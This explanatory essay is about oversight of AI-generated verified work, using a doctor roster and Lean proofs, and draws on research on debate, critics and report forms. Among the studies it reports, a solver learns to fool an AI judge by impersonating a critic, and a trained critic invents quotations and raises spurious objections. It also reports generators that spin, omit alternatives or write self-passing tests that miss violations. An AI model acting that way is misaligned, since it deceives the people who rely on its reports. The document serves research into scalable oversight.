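Using a model from a different developer is the easiest step, and it helps. In *Chain-of-Models* (2026), a second model from the same family corrected only part of a judge's bias, while one from another family did better on three of the four biases tested. No outside model was best against all four.

Different training data is harder to arrange. Developers draw on much of the same internet, often train on text from one another's models, and seldom publish the details. A buyer can compare the models' outputs instead. Tieman and Markou (2026) do this in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They compress pairs of answers to the same open-ended questions with a file-compression program. If two answers take up much less space when compressed together than when compressed separately, they share patterns. They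 also shuffle the characters in each answer to estimate how much of the similarity comes only from having similar character frequencies, and they remove that part.

Across 38 models and ten unrelated tests, pairs with less similar patterns shared fewer wrong answers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, shared failure fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the least similar, so even the least similar pairs failed together more often than chance. Comparing the meanings of the answers did not predict shared failure in this way, so two models whose answers sound different can still fail together.

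The explainer also needs a different reward from the generator's. An explainer trained for approval would share the generator's incentive to oversell, even if it repeated none of the generator's factual errors. Rewarding it when readers answer correctly, as in the adapted game with two explainers, would weaken that incentive.

Finally, the explainer should not see the generator's context, including the earlier conversation and the commentary. In Amster and colleagues' experiments, just showing the translator the original request lowered the overall score by up to 3.0 points.

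Choosing a more independent model can reduce accuracy. If an OpenAI model generated the artifact, the manager might avoid GPT-6.1 Sol and choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. With the longer prompt, Kimi caught 75.9% of mismatches and Sol caught 92.7%. A manager who can afford both could use both and investigate an alarm from either.

### Removing names and comments

Comments in the artifact and names such as FairRoster can sway even an explainer that never sees the generator's commentary, so they should be removed first.

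Comments are easy to delete. Qiu and colleagues removed them from all 197 cases, along with the bodies of the proofs.

Names need more care, because the artifact stops working if a definition's name changes but a theorem still uses the old one. A program can replace each of the generator's names with a neutral label, such as Rule1, everywhere it appears. The checker can then confirm that the renamed artifact still passes. Names from an established library can stay, since the generator did not choose them and their definitions are public. The explainer now has to work out from the definition that Rule1 means "every doctor works at least one night". Afterwards, the program can show the original names beside the explanation to help readers navigate the artifact.

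Renaming can make complicated work harder to follow, because good names help both people and models understand it. An explainer that reads 200 neutral labels may lose track of them. Qiu and colleagues kept the names, and their experiment does not show whether this helped or misled the six models. As a compromise, the explainer could write one account from the original and another from the renamed version. If only the first describes the roster as fair, the word "fair" probably came from a name.

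Paltenghi and Chandra (2026) apply a similar rule to the explanation itself in *AfterVibe*, a system that describes AI-written programs. They instruct the explainer to leave out names from the code unless the reader needs them. This makes it harder for the explainer to copy an impressive name instead of describing what the code does.

### Who checks the explainer?

If the manager needs an explainer because the generator is untrustworthy, the explainer seems to need checking too, but the chain of checks doesn't have to be endless. It can stop at any question that can be answered without relying on another model's opinion. For example, the manager can count A's nights, and the checker can test whether a 4-4-4 roster passes.

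To make this practical, an expert can take a random sample of explanations and compare each one slowly with the artifact. If 5% of the explanations contain a serious error, a sample of 20 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 59 has a 95% chance. The sample has to be random, and the explainer should have no information about which explanations the expert will read. Because people also misread formal statements, the expert should use the checker wherever possible.

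Using several explainers also helps, but taking a vote loses much of the benefit. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Pombal and colleagues had better results with a panel of models from five families, which matched or improved on its members' accuracy and reduced their bias without removing it.

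For verified work, disagreement between explainers is often more useful than a majority vote. If two explainers write that the rules force A to work six nights and a third disagrees, the checker can show that the two are wrong by accepting a roster in which A works four.

Rodriguez and colleagues used the rebuilding test on compliance certificates. Paltenghi and Chandra applied it to 72 software projects and graded each rebuilt program out of 6. The grade combined ordinary software tests, a list of required behaviors that did not come from the explanation, and an overall judgment by a model. The average grade rose from 5.06 to 5.74 after the system revised weak explanations. In one case, a program rebuilt from the developer's own summary scored 0.5, partly because the summary left out the requirement to count failed readings separately from failed deletions. The test is only partly independent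 because models do much of the grading.

Tests with known answers can measure how reliable an explainer is before anyone uses it. *CriticLean* (2025) offers 500 pairs of mathematical problems and Lean statements, half of them faithful. People checked 450 pairs, and the other 50 failed to compile. *SWE-Proof* (2026) describes a similar test for software specifications, in which AI auditors write correct and faulty programs and label each with the verdict it should get. Errors in the answer key make such tests less reliable. A key from a model checker is exact, but one that an AI model helped write can contain that model's mistakes.

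The hospital could build its own test with a short program that generates hundreds of rosters and counts how each one splits the night shifts. Mixing these rosters in with real work would also make it harder for an explainer to behave well only when it recognizes a test.

Omissions remain hard to find by any of these methods, because three explainers could all leave out the 4-4-4 rotation without disagreeing about anything.

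## Does an adversarial critic bring out what was left out?

A separate explainer may leave out the 4-4-4 rotation simply because it has no incentive to look for alternatives. An adversarial critic, by contrast, studies the generator's work and earns a reward for naming what the commentary omits, such as an assumption that could fail or a better roster that would also pass. If the critic is good, the generator also gains less by hiding an alternative, because the critic will probably reveal it anyway.

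Most of the evidence comes from research on how people or weaker AI models can supervise models with more knowledge. In these experiments, one or more AI advisers try to persuade a judge, who must decide which answer to a question is right.

### Consultancy, debate and proposer-critic debate

In *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for one answer. The researchers usually assign the answer, so the adviser argues for the wrong one about half the time. A manager who has only the generator's commentary is in much the same position as a judge in consultancy.

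In *debate*, two advisers argue for opposite answers. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018, hoping that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

In *proposer-critic debate*, a proposer works out its own answer and defends it, a critic is free to agree or disagree, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Without the critic, this is called *open consultancy*. Of these protocols, proposer-critic debate is the closest to verified work, because there too the generator chooses what to deliver and an honest critic may find nothing wrong.

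### What debate does for people

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about ten scientific and technical developments that few non-experts know well. One question was whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flight or only supported exploratory research. Participants chose between a true and a false statement, read arguments by Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half started with a mistaken general belief about the topic.

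The researchers analyzed 507 human judgments across five conditions. In the plain debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In consultancy, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance.

The debate percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 after it. That is a real improvement, but the final score is not impressive, because 92 people guessing would do at least that well about 9% of the time. The debate group also started ten points below the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve.

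Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, ran a larger experiment on a subject people already had strong opinions about. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. The advisers, both GPT-4o, cited sources and answered the judges' questions. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

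| Experiment | Set-up | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Carro and colleagues | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |

A lone adviser can change many judges' answers, even though the averages for consultancy are flat. Of the judges who started with the right answer, only 49.3% were still right at the end when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Of those who started with the wrong answer, 74.7% switched to the right one when the consultant argued for it. These effects roughly cancel out in the averages, but whether consultancy helps depends largely on whether the adviser is honest.

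Adding an opponent mainly helped judges who were already right keep their answers. Among judges with mainstream views, 22.9% of consultancy sessions ended with the judge giving up a correct answer, compared with 8.6% of debates. For skeptical judges, debate's advantage in final accuracy was 4.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance.

### When a critic helps an AI judge

A busy manager might let another model read the debate and report the result. Carro and colleagues also tested models as judges, with mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite significant, and the small model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The researchers suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The models' training data probably included the relevant facts, so most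 of the models had little to gain.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examined more closely what makes a critic useful. Proposer models wrote solutions to 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, all with answers that software could check. A weaker model then judged each solution after either open consultancy or a debate between the proposer and a critic.

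The critic helped in three of five pairings of a strong model with a weaker judge. The researchers scored judges on a measure that gives right and wrong solutions equal weight, so a judge could not do well by approving everything. The judges in those three pairings gained 14 to 16 points, although one of these gains shrank to 7 under a simpler prompt. Most importantly, they accepted 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points fewer wrong solutions without rejecting noticeably more right ones. In the programming pairing where the critic helped, the judge scored much lower with two independent consultants than with a critic.

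In the other two pairings the critic made no difference, and Elasky and colleagues identify two conditions that were not met there. One is that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. Being better at checking solutions than at producing them is not enough, since that was true of every model in the experiment, including those whose critiques were useless.

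A critic also helps only if the judge checks its claims. In the successful pairings, judges nearly always worked through the problem themselves. In one of the unsuccessful pairings, the judge did so in 82% of its correct verdicts after consultancy but in only 31% after a debate, when it mostly summarized the two accounts. A manager could easily do the same by reading a commentary and a critique and siding with whichever sounds more reasonable, instead of counting the nights, which would settle the matter.

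Rebuttals added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's opening statement agreed with judges who saw the full exchange on 94% to 99% of verdicts. A single independent critique may therefore be enough for questions with a right answer.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, and no people acted as judges. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier work in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critiques sometimes included invented problems.

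### Noticing what is missing

All of these experiments score right answers against wrong ones. In every debate somebody defends a false statement, and in proposer-critic debate the critic's main job is to catch wrong solutions. Commentary on a verified roster may be entirely true, and a critic that looks only for errors would then find none.

There is some reason to think an adversarial critic would help. In earlier reading-comprehension experiments, which Elasky and colleagues review, debate could beat consultancy when only the advisers could see the text, but its advantage weakened when the judge could see the text too. A manager who has never heard of the 4-4-4 rotation also lacks a decisive piece of information, and a critic could supply it.

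But the critic has to notice the omission first, and AI models are much worse at this than at spotting errors. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to correct lists of words that share a meaning. The researchers had added two wrong words to some lists and removed two right words from others. Two mid-sized models caught 71% and 86% of the wrong words but restored only 10% and 15% of the missing ones. A larger model restored 37.5%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported additions to each list that had nothing missing.

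Synonyms are a matter of opinion, so the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.1 and a mechanical rule, such as "contains a double letter". The model saw all 15 candidate words and could have found any omission by checking each one. It still proposed additions to lists that were already complete almost as often as it restored missing words.

AI judges show the same weakness with medical notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges on notes of medical consultations, each paired with a copy that contained one deliberate fault. Eight versions of the judge scored the faulty note lower 79% to 94% of the time when the fault was an added or altered statement, but 50% to 63% of the time when it was an omission, where chance is 50%. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), AI judges read worked solutions from which the researchers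 had deleted a necessary step. The best judge objected to 22% of them, though approving a solution is defensible when a reader can easily fill the gap.

Chen and colleagues explain that a reviewer can see a wrong item on the page and question it, but has to think of a missing item before questioning it. Even a reviewer with perfect judgment cannot be sure that a list is complete without checking every candidate or having some other proof.

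People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as other errors. But they caught only a quarter to a third of either, so a human critic may still miss most omissions.

Changing the critic's task helps more than telling it to try harder. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts from the consultation and then check the note for each one. One version flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. Another flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the complete ones. Both still missed most omissions, but none of the eight ordinary judges could reliably tell a single note with an omission from a complete one.

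Chen and colleagues found that models that were bad at listing the members of a set could write a short program for the set's rule almost perfectly. Two leading models also nearly closed the gap on that task when allowed to reason before answering, so critics that reason at length may do better than the figures above suggest.

A critic can also redo the work instead of inspecting it. *VADE* (2026) describes a system that prepares analysis tasks and reference answers from professional sources. A second model redid the analysis independently and found defects in some of the answers. When the researchers replaced it with an inspector that only read the answer and looked for faults, the inspector completely missed 32% of those defects. It did worst where the answer was sensible but the evidence also supported another reasonable answer, missing 16 of 28 such cases. The comparison is biased toward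 redoing the work, because it includes only defects found that way. Even so, those 28 cases are close to the manager's problem, since the 6-5-1 roster is acceptable but other rosters are too.

This suggests that the critic should build a roster of its own from the rules before it reads the generator's.

### A second roster that also passes

When the work is verified, the critic can submit an alternative artifact, and the checker that passed the original can test it. In an ordinary debate, the critic's objection is more prose for the judge to weigh.

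For the roster, the critic starts with the two rules. It chooses something a manager might care about and a program can measure, such as the gap between the busiest and the least busy doctor. It then looks for a passing roster with a small gap and finds the plain rotation. It looks at the generator's roster only after that. The checker tests both rosters, and a short program counts the nights.

| | Generator's roster | Critic's roster |
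|---|---|---|
| Nights 1 to 12 | A B A B A B A B A B A C | A B C A B C A B C A B C |
| Passes both rules | Yes | Yes |
| Nights for A, B and C | 6, 5 and 1 | 4, 4 and 4 |
| Gap between busiest and least busy | 5 | 0 |
| Shortest break between one doctor's shifts | One night | Two nights |

The manager does not have to trust the critic for any of this, because the checker rejects any failing roster and anyone can repeat the count. The table shows the alternative that the commentary left out. It also weakens the commentary's claim about everyone's rest, because the rotation gives each doctor a longer break.

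Such a counter-proposal also makes it easier to meet the two conditions that Elasky and colleagues identified. The critic only has to find one better roster, not judge rosters well in general. The checker verifies the critic's claim, so the claim cannot pass merely because it sounds reasonable.

The critic can expose a dropped assumption in the same way. Suppose the commentary includes the claim that night cover is guaranteed. The critic adds a rule that C cannot work on the twelfth night because of illness, then resubmits the generator's roster, and the checker rejects it. For a theorem, the critic could submit a proof of the same conclusion from fewer assumptions, which would show that the original result was weaker than necessary.

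Checkable counter-proposals also allow a better reward, which the critic gets whenever its roster passes the check and does better on a measure the manager cares about, whether or not its argument persuades anyone.

For a problem this small, a simple program can serve as the critic. About 18% of the passing rosters split the nights 4-4-4, so a program that picks ten at random has an 86% chance of including at least one such roster. A program could also check all 6,144 passing rosters and report that only 138 of them, or 2.2%, split the nights at least as unevenly as the generator's roster. Because this check covers every passing roster, it removes the doubt that Chen and colleagues describe.

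### When nobody finds an alternative

Few real problems are this small. A hospital with 300 nurses and dozens of rules has far too many possible rosters to list, and finding even one that satisfies the rules can be hard. In mathematics, a critic who suspects that a long proof could be replaced by a much shorter one may have to do as much work to find the shorter proof as the generator did to find the long one.

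When a critic finds no better alternative, the result is therefore hard to interpret. There may be none, or the critic may have been too weak to find one or stopped too early. The hospital could make this easier by first testing the critic on deliberately lopsided rosters for which a better one is known to exist, and recording how often it finds an improvement.

Suppose the manager thinks there is a 50% chance that a better roster exists. If the critic finds one in 90% of the test cases and then finds nothing in the real case, the chance falls to about 9%. If it succeeds in 37% of the test cases, roughly the best rate that Fox and colleagues achieved on medical notes, the chance falls only to 39%. These figures assume that the test cases are as hard as the real one. A generator that hides alternatives would tend to do so on problems harder than the test cases.

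The critics of word lists and medical notes raised many false alarms. The checker does remove that difficulty, because a roster that fails the rules never reaches the manager.

### When "better" depends on values

The checker can confirm that the 4-4-4 roster passes, and a program can confirm that it is more even, but neither can establish that the manager should prefer it. An even split could be the worse choice if C is coming back from sick leave, or if A asked for extra nights because they pay more.

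Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, studied debates about questions of this kind. They collected moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, recorded four AI models' positions on each, and kept the 145 on which the models gave consistent answers. They then asked each model to choose a side to defend before a judge whose described personality clashed with the model's position. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favor. An AI judge found them more persuasive when they argued for their original position, although another model rated their arguments for the opposite side as better written. When the debaters took turns, the one who spoke second had a significant advantage.

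All three effects could distort a critic's advice. A critic that has read the manager's opinions may offer only alternatives that fit them. It may argue more effectively for the kind of fairness it favors. It also normally speaks second, because it replies to an existing commentary. The experiment used only AI judges, so the size of these effects on people is unknown.

On questions of value, the critic should describe the trade-off rather than recommend a roster. It could write, "This roster gives A two fewer nights, B one fewer and C three more." The manager can check every part of that sentence and then make the choice.

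A rebuttal may be worth the manager's time here. The generator may have a relevant fact that is in neither the rules nor the roster, such as C's sick leave, and one short reply would reveal it. Rebuttals added nothing in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, but there the judge could work out the right answers from the material it was given.

### Trivial objections and slanted critics

A critic can also report too many alternatives. Most of the other rosters that pass the check are uninteresting, such as the generator's roster with A and B swapped. A manager who receives forty alternatives will probably stop reading before reaching the one that matters.

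Training can encourage this habit. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model to solve mathematics problems and criticize solutions. A weaker AI judge decided whether each solution was right, and the critic received a higher reward the less confident the judge was in the solution. The critic did some good. Without one, the solver learned to fool the judge, and by about 60% of the way through training almost all its solutions included remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. With a critic, the judge's decisions stayed more accurate, and the solver's best accuracy was about two percentage points higher.

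The critic's behavior was less encouraging. Early in training it often conceded that a solution was correct, but later it rarely did. It learned to quibble over ambiguous wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. Instructions to confirm correct solutions and raise only serious flaws made no difference, because the reward favored the opposite. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic routinely invented quotations from the solution and put its accusations in capital letters.

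In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every exchange. Limits of 50 to 150 words curbed this, but Kenton and colleagues point out that a short critique may not have room to explain a subtle error.

A checkable counter-proposal needs less room. The hospital could accept only alternatives that improve on the generator's roster by some measure the manager has chosen, such as evenness or length of breaks, and show only the best one for each measure. It would then reject an alternative that just swaps A and B. But the critic could no longer raise a concern that nobody had thought to measure, so it should also be allowed one short objection in its own words.

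Even a useful counter-proposal can be slanted, because the critic makes free choices too. Suppose it submits C A C B C A C B A B A B. This roster passes, and each doctor works four nights, so it scores as well for evenness as the plain rotation. But C works all four shifts in the first seven nights and then has five nights off, while A and B alternate for the last four nights. A critic that favored C, or that stopped at the first even split it found, could call this roster perfectly fair and mention only the totals.

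The remedy is to let a second critic or the generator challenge the critic's roster on the same terms. The generator now has an incentive to point out what the critic left out. It could submit the plain rotation, which is just as even as the critic's roster and spreads each doctor's shifts over the whole period. The manager would then get the best of the three rosters from the model that originally left it out.

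## Can a standard report form replace free commentary?

A critic can answer a slanted commentary, but the generator still controls what the commentary covers. With a report form, somebody else sets the coverage in advance as a fixed list of fields, and every description of an artifact must fill in all of them in the same order.

A standard form has a field for how the nights are split, so the generator can no longer write about everyone's rest and leave the split out. The form also makes omissions easier to see. A manager who has never thought about other rosters won't notice that free prose mentions none, but an empty field labeled "known alternatives" is much harder to overlook.

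But the entry "none" could mean either that somebody searched every passing roster and found nothing better, or that nobody looked. The form should require the writer to say which, and to describe how far the search went.

### A form for the roster

The form below has five fields, filled in for the 6-5-1 roster. It assumes that the manager asked for one doctor each night, a night off between shifts, and fair shares, and that only the first two became rules. In the last column, "machine" means an ordinary program with no AI model.

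| Field | Entry | Who filled it in | Can a machine do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the checker confirmed | Exactly one of A, B and C works each of the twelve nights. Nobody works two nights running. | A separate explainer, from the rules | In part. It can copy the formal rules but not put them into words. |
| Assumptions and axioms | Each doctor can work the assigned nights. The rules do not allow for illness. | The explainer | In part. It can list a proof's axioms, but not what the rules take for granted about the hospital. |
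| Differences from the request | The manager asked for fair shares. No rule covers this. | A second model, which compared the rules with the request | No |
| Free choices | Each doctor could work anywhere from 0 to 6 nights. This roster gives A six, B five and C one. | A counting program | Yes, once somebody has named what to count |
| Known alternatives | A, B, C repeated four times also passes and gives each doctor four nights. The search covered all 6,144 passing rosters. | A search program | Yes, if the problem is small enough to search |

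The generator filled in none of this. It can add a signed note at the end, for example that C is coming back from sick leave.

For a theorem, the last two fields need different questions, such as whether the result holds with fewer assumptions and whether a stronger version is already known. The form has no field for importance because a generator could exaggerate it there as easily as in prose, and no program could correct the entry.

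### Forms that mathematicians already use

A working form of this kind exists for Lean proofs. According to Lean's project history, Kim Morrison launched Palomar, a public registry of verified mathematics, in August 2026. Terence Tao sits on its scientific advisory board. In *Palomar*, on the blog What's new, he explained that AI-generated proofs had multiplied and that non-experts in Lean struggle to tell whether a collection of Lean files proves the claimed result.

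Each submission to Palomar has a file of at most 1,000 lines with only the advertised statements and the definitions they need. It serves the same purpose as EconCSLib's interface file. The proofs go elsewhere, and the comparator tool confirms that they prove exactly those statements. A separate form records where the result comes from, who wrote the formalization, what automation they used, how faithful the formalization is to its source, and what review it has had. For each source, the authors must choose one of five relationships, such as "formalizes", "adapts" or "independently proves".

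Palomar's designers also anticipated careless form-filling. People often leave a template's plausible default values in place, so Palomar's placeholders for fields such as review status and automation method are deliberately invalid, and a script lists any that remain. Authors may leave a list in the form empty only where the template's comments permit it. According to the instructions, a passing check does not establish a result's significance, novelty or fidelity to a source.

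OpenAI used a similar form for the ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026). The form lists twelve main theorems, each with its exact Lean name, file and axioms, and gives the review status as "agent-reviewed". As noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out, someone checking the translation has twelve statements to read instead of 249 pages.

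That entry is candid, but the reader also needs to know how independent the agent was. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's account, in which a version of Astra found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote the Lean proofs and narrations of its thinking. One model therefore had a part in the argument, the manuscript and the formal statement, but a reader could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation. This is why the roster's form names a writer for every entry instead of one author for the whole.

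In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger collection. Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* puts it at 719 manuscripts. Qiu and colleagues describe one manuscript, about a group from geometry, that differs from its Lean version. The manuscript requires a two-dimensional simplicial complex, which is a space built from points, edges and triangles, but the Lean version doesn't require the space to be two-dimensional. OpenAI admits this in a scope document, which describes what the formalization covers.

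An entry like this should also explain whether the difference makes the theorem stronger or weaker. Dropping the condition that a space is two-dimensional makes a theorem cover more cases if the condition is an assumption, but weakens the result if it is part of the conclusion. The location of this admission also matters, because it is in a separate file in the code repository, where someone who reads only the manuscript will not see it.

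The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany and colleagues, 2026) is the profession's broadest statement on the subject so far. A working group published it on June 2, 2026, and the International Mathematical Union endorsed it. It asks authors to include in their papers a section titled "Tool and computational resource disclosure". It also asks them to give precise references, provide formal proofs where feasible, and state explicitly when they cannot trace an idea to its source.

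The declaration notes that a formal proof can mislead through the translation between computer code and human concepts. But it does not ask authors to list how their formal statement differs from the result they claim, or what assumptions it adds. A paper could meet the declaration's disclosure request by naming a model and the computing time, and still not mention a missing condition. The declaration's working group expects the form of the disclosure section to change, so journals could add a field for these differences and assumptions.

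### Auditing a paper claim by claim

Someone has to find the differences before anyone can enter them in a form. *What Has Actually Been Proved?* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) describes LeanTrail, a tool that labels each definition, lemma and theorem in a paper.

| Label | What exists for this part of the paper |
|---|---|
| Formalized | An equivalent Lean statement with a complete proof |
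| Statement only | An equivalent Lean statement whose proof is unfinished or whose status is unknown |
| Partial | A version that differs in some way that matters |
| Blueprint only | An equivalent entry in the project's written plan, but no matching Lean statement |
| Missing | No match |

A search program picks candidate Lean statements, and an AI model judges which of them, if any, matches the paper. An ordinary program determines whether the proof is complete by tracing everything it depends on. The model never receives that result and cannot change it, so it may misjudge whether a statement matches the paper, but it cannot make an unfinished proof count as finished.

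One of the papers proves a bound on sets of numbers that contain no three evenly spaced members. The paper requires a single constant for all cases, but the Lean version lets the constant vary from case to case, which is a weaker claim. LeanTrail labeled that theorem "Partial". A lemma in the same project has a faithful Lean statement, but its proof relies on another proof that nobody has finished. A single figure for the project's progress would hide both problems.

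To test the labels, two people familiar with Lean agreed on the correct label for each of 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail matched them 91.8% of the time with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol. These figures are somewhat flattering because 50 of the 98 items were missing altogether, and LeanTrail almost never got those wrong.

The two models also made different mistakes. When Gemini's judgment led to the label "Formalized", the label was wrong 17.9% of the time. With GPT-6 Sol, the label was never wrong, but only about half of the items that qualified for it received it, because Sol flagged harmless differences such as a rounded threshold. Only seven items qualified, so both rates are rough. Sol's errors are still preferable in a report form, because a false alarm does less harm than a missed mismatch.

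The audit procedure in *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), a project in quantum complexity theory, also distinguishes an "unfaithful statement", such as one with extra assumptions, from a "boundary condition", where the extra assumption appears to be mathematically necessary. Authors sometimes leave out a condition that every specialist takes for granted, but it has to be written down in Lean. A report form that put both cases in one category would make legitimate repairs look like defects.

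Qiu and colleagues' test cases suggest which questions should come first in the "differences" field. Of their 110 mismatches, 48 involved the wrong domain or assumptions, 30 a wrong formula or quantity, and 26 a missing property or part of the conclusion. Another 22 involved the wrong kind of object, and eight involved the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is", as in the example of the varying constant. Some cases had more than one fault.

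### When the generator fills in the form

*FCP* (Shashank, 2026) shows what can happen when a generator supplies its own evidence. A shop wants a program that calculates the bill at checkout. Shipping is free from $50, and adding an item must never lower the bill. These two rules conflict, because a $49.99 cart costs $54.98 with shipping and a $50 cart costs $50. Three AI models all noticed the conflict, and each resolved it differently. Each model also wrote between 134 and 745 tests for its own program, and every program passed all of its tests but broke one of the shop's rules.

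Each model could truthfully have entered "all tests passed" in a form's evidence field. Across ten such tasks with a planted conflict, the models' programs violated the requests 33 times, and the models' own tests caught none of the violations.

Shashank's system starts from the request instead. Two models each translate every requirement into formal terms, without access to the program or to each other's work. Software then looks for a concrete case that one translation allows and the other forbids, and a person decides which translation is right. The software also looks for conflicting requirements. For the shop, it reduces the problem to plain questions, such as which rule takes priority at $50.

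Two features of the system would be useful in a report form. It searches for pairs of different outputs that both satisfy the request, as DafnyCert does with specifications, and such a pair could go into the "free choices" field. It also requires a reason whenever a requirement has no formal version. If "fair shares" had no formal rule, it would stay on the list with a note such as "the request does not define fair".

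The system found nine of the ten planted conflicts before any program existed, and it wrongly approved 3 of the 33 violations. All three errors came from one task, in which both translations and all three programs interpreted an ambiguous phrase the same way. Two writers who fill in a field independently can therefore agree and both be wrong.

### Checking the claims and ignoring the reasons

In a stricter design, free prose does not count toward approval. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) applies this design to AI agents that act through software tools, for example by exporting customer records. Before each action, the agent fills in a form with entries such as the tool it will use, how many records it will affect, how risky the action is, and whether any untrusted document was involved. A server compares the entries with its own records of what the user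 asked for and what the rules permit.

If an entry contradicts those records, the server blocks the action. If something is missing or uncertain, a person has to review it. The action goes ahead only if every entry matches and the server does not class it as high-risk.

Suppose a user has authorized an export of up to 50 records. An agent that declares 40 and tries to export 30 is within bounds, because the number attempted is no larger than the number declared, and the number declared is no larger than the number authorized. An agent that declares 60 and tries to export 60 has described its action accurately, but the server blocks the export because 60 exceeds the authorized limit. Comparing only the form with the action would not reveal this problem.

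The agent can attach a reason in prose, but the server does not loosen its checks, however good the reason is. If the agent reports high uncertainty on the form, the action goes to a reviewer, but reporting low uncertainty gives the agent no advantage.

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, of which 96 contained an outright contradiction, and compared four versions of the check.

| What the system requires | Contradictions let through, out of 96 |
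|---|---:|
| Any reason in prose | 60 (62.5%) |
| A completed form, with nobody checking the entries | 55 (57.3%) |
| A form whose entries match the proposed action | 35 (36.5%) |
| A form whose entries match the action and the server's own records | 0 |

Requiring a form made little difference until something checked the entries. The first version stopped 36 contradictions only because it sent every high-risk action to a reviewer regardless of the reason.

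The zero in the last row shows that the program works as designed, because Zhu and Wang defined the right outcome for each scenario by the same rules that the server applies. It does not show how many contradictions the server would catch in real use, where an agent might adapt to the rules. When they reused twelve attacks from an existing test, the simplest version already held every attack for review, and the full check only changed "review" to "deny".

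Zhu and Wang also had four AI models fill in the form, with the relevant facts in the prompt. Two models led to the right outcome on all 24 first attempts. Another, Nemotron 3 Nano, produced a valid form only twice in 24 attempts. Feedback on errors did not reliably help. In the original record, eight answers went from right to wrong after feedback, and three went from wrong to right.

The same one-way rule would suit the roster, because the hospital could use the generator's information without having to trust it. If the generator entered "A works four nights" for the 6-5-1 roster, a counting program would reject the form. The generator's note about C's sick leave could prompt the manager to make a phone call, but it could not remove the 4-4-4 roster from the list of alternatives.

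### What clinical trials suggest

Medicine has far more experience with this problem. Researchers who run a clinical trial know their data better than their readers do, and they often want the treatment to look good. They can make it look good without writing anything false, which medical researchers call *spin*. For instance, they might stress a group of patients who improved when the trial as a whole found no clear benefit.

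In *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials in the Field of Cancer*, Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014) measured the effect of spin on readers. They took published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant and rewrote each one to remove the spin. Of 300 clinicians with research experience, half read an original abstract and half read a rewritten one. Those who read the original abstracts rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a 0–10 scale (p = 0.03).

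That is a modest shift, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35. The same readers rated the trials with spin as less rigorous, by 0.59 points, yet still thought better of the treatment. A later experiment by Shinohara and colleagues (2017) found no measurable effect from overstating only the conclusions of abstracts about psychiatric treatments.

Since 1996, medical journals have had CONSORT, a standard list of what a trial report must include. A Cochrane review by Turner, Shamseer and colleagues (2012) combined 50 evaluations covering more than 16,000 trials. Reports in journals that endorsed CONSORT were more complete on 25 of 27 measures than those in other journals, though the difference was statistically significant for only five. Journals that endorse a standard may also have better editors, so CONSORT may not explain all of the difference.

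The review measured completeness, not freedom from spin. Ghannad, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a remedy for spin in *A randomized trial of an editorial intervention to reduce spin in the abstract's conclusion of manuscripts showed no significant effect*. When the journal BMJ Open asked authors to revise their papers, some also received instructions for removing spin from the abstract's conclusion. After revision, 57% of the papers in that group still had spin, compared with 63% of the others. With 54 papers in each group, the trial could have missed a useful effect, but the instructions plainly did not solve the problem.

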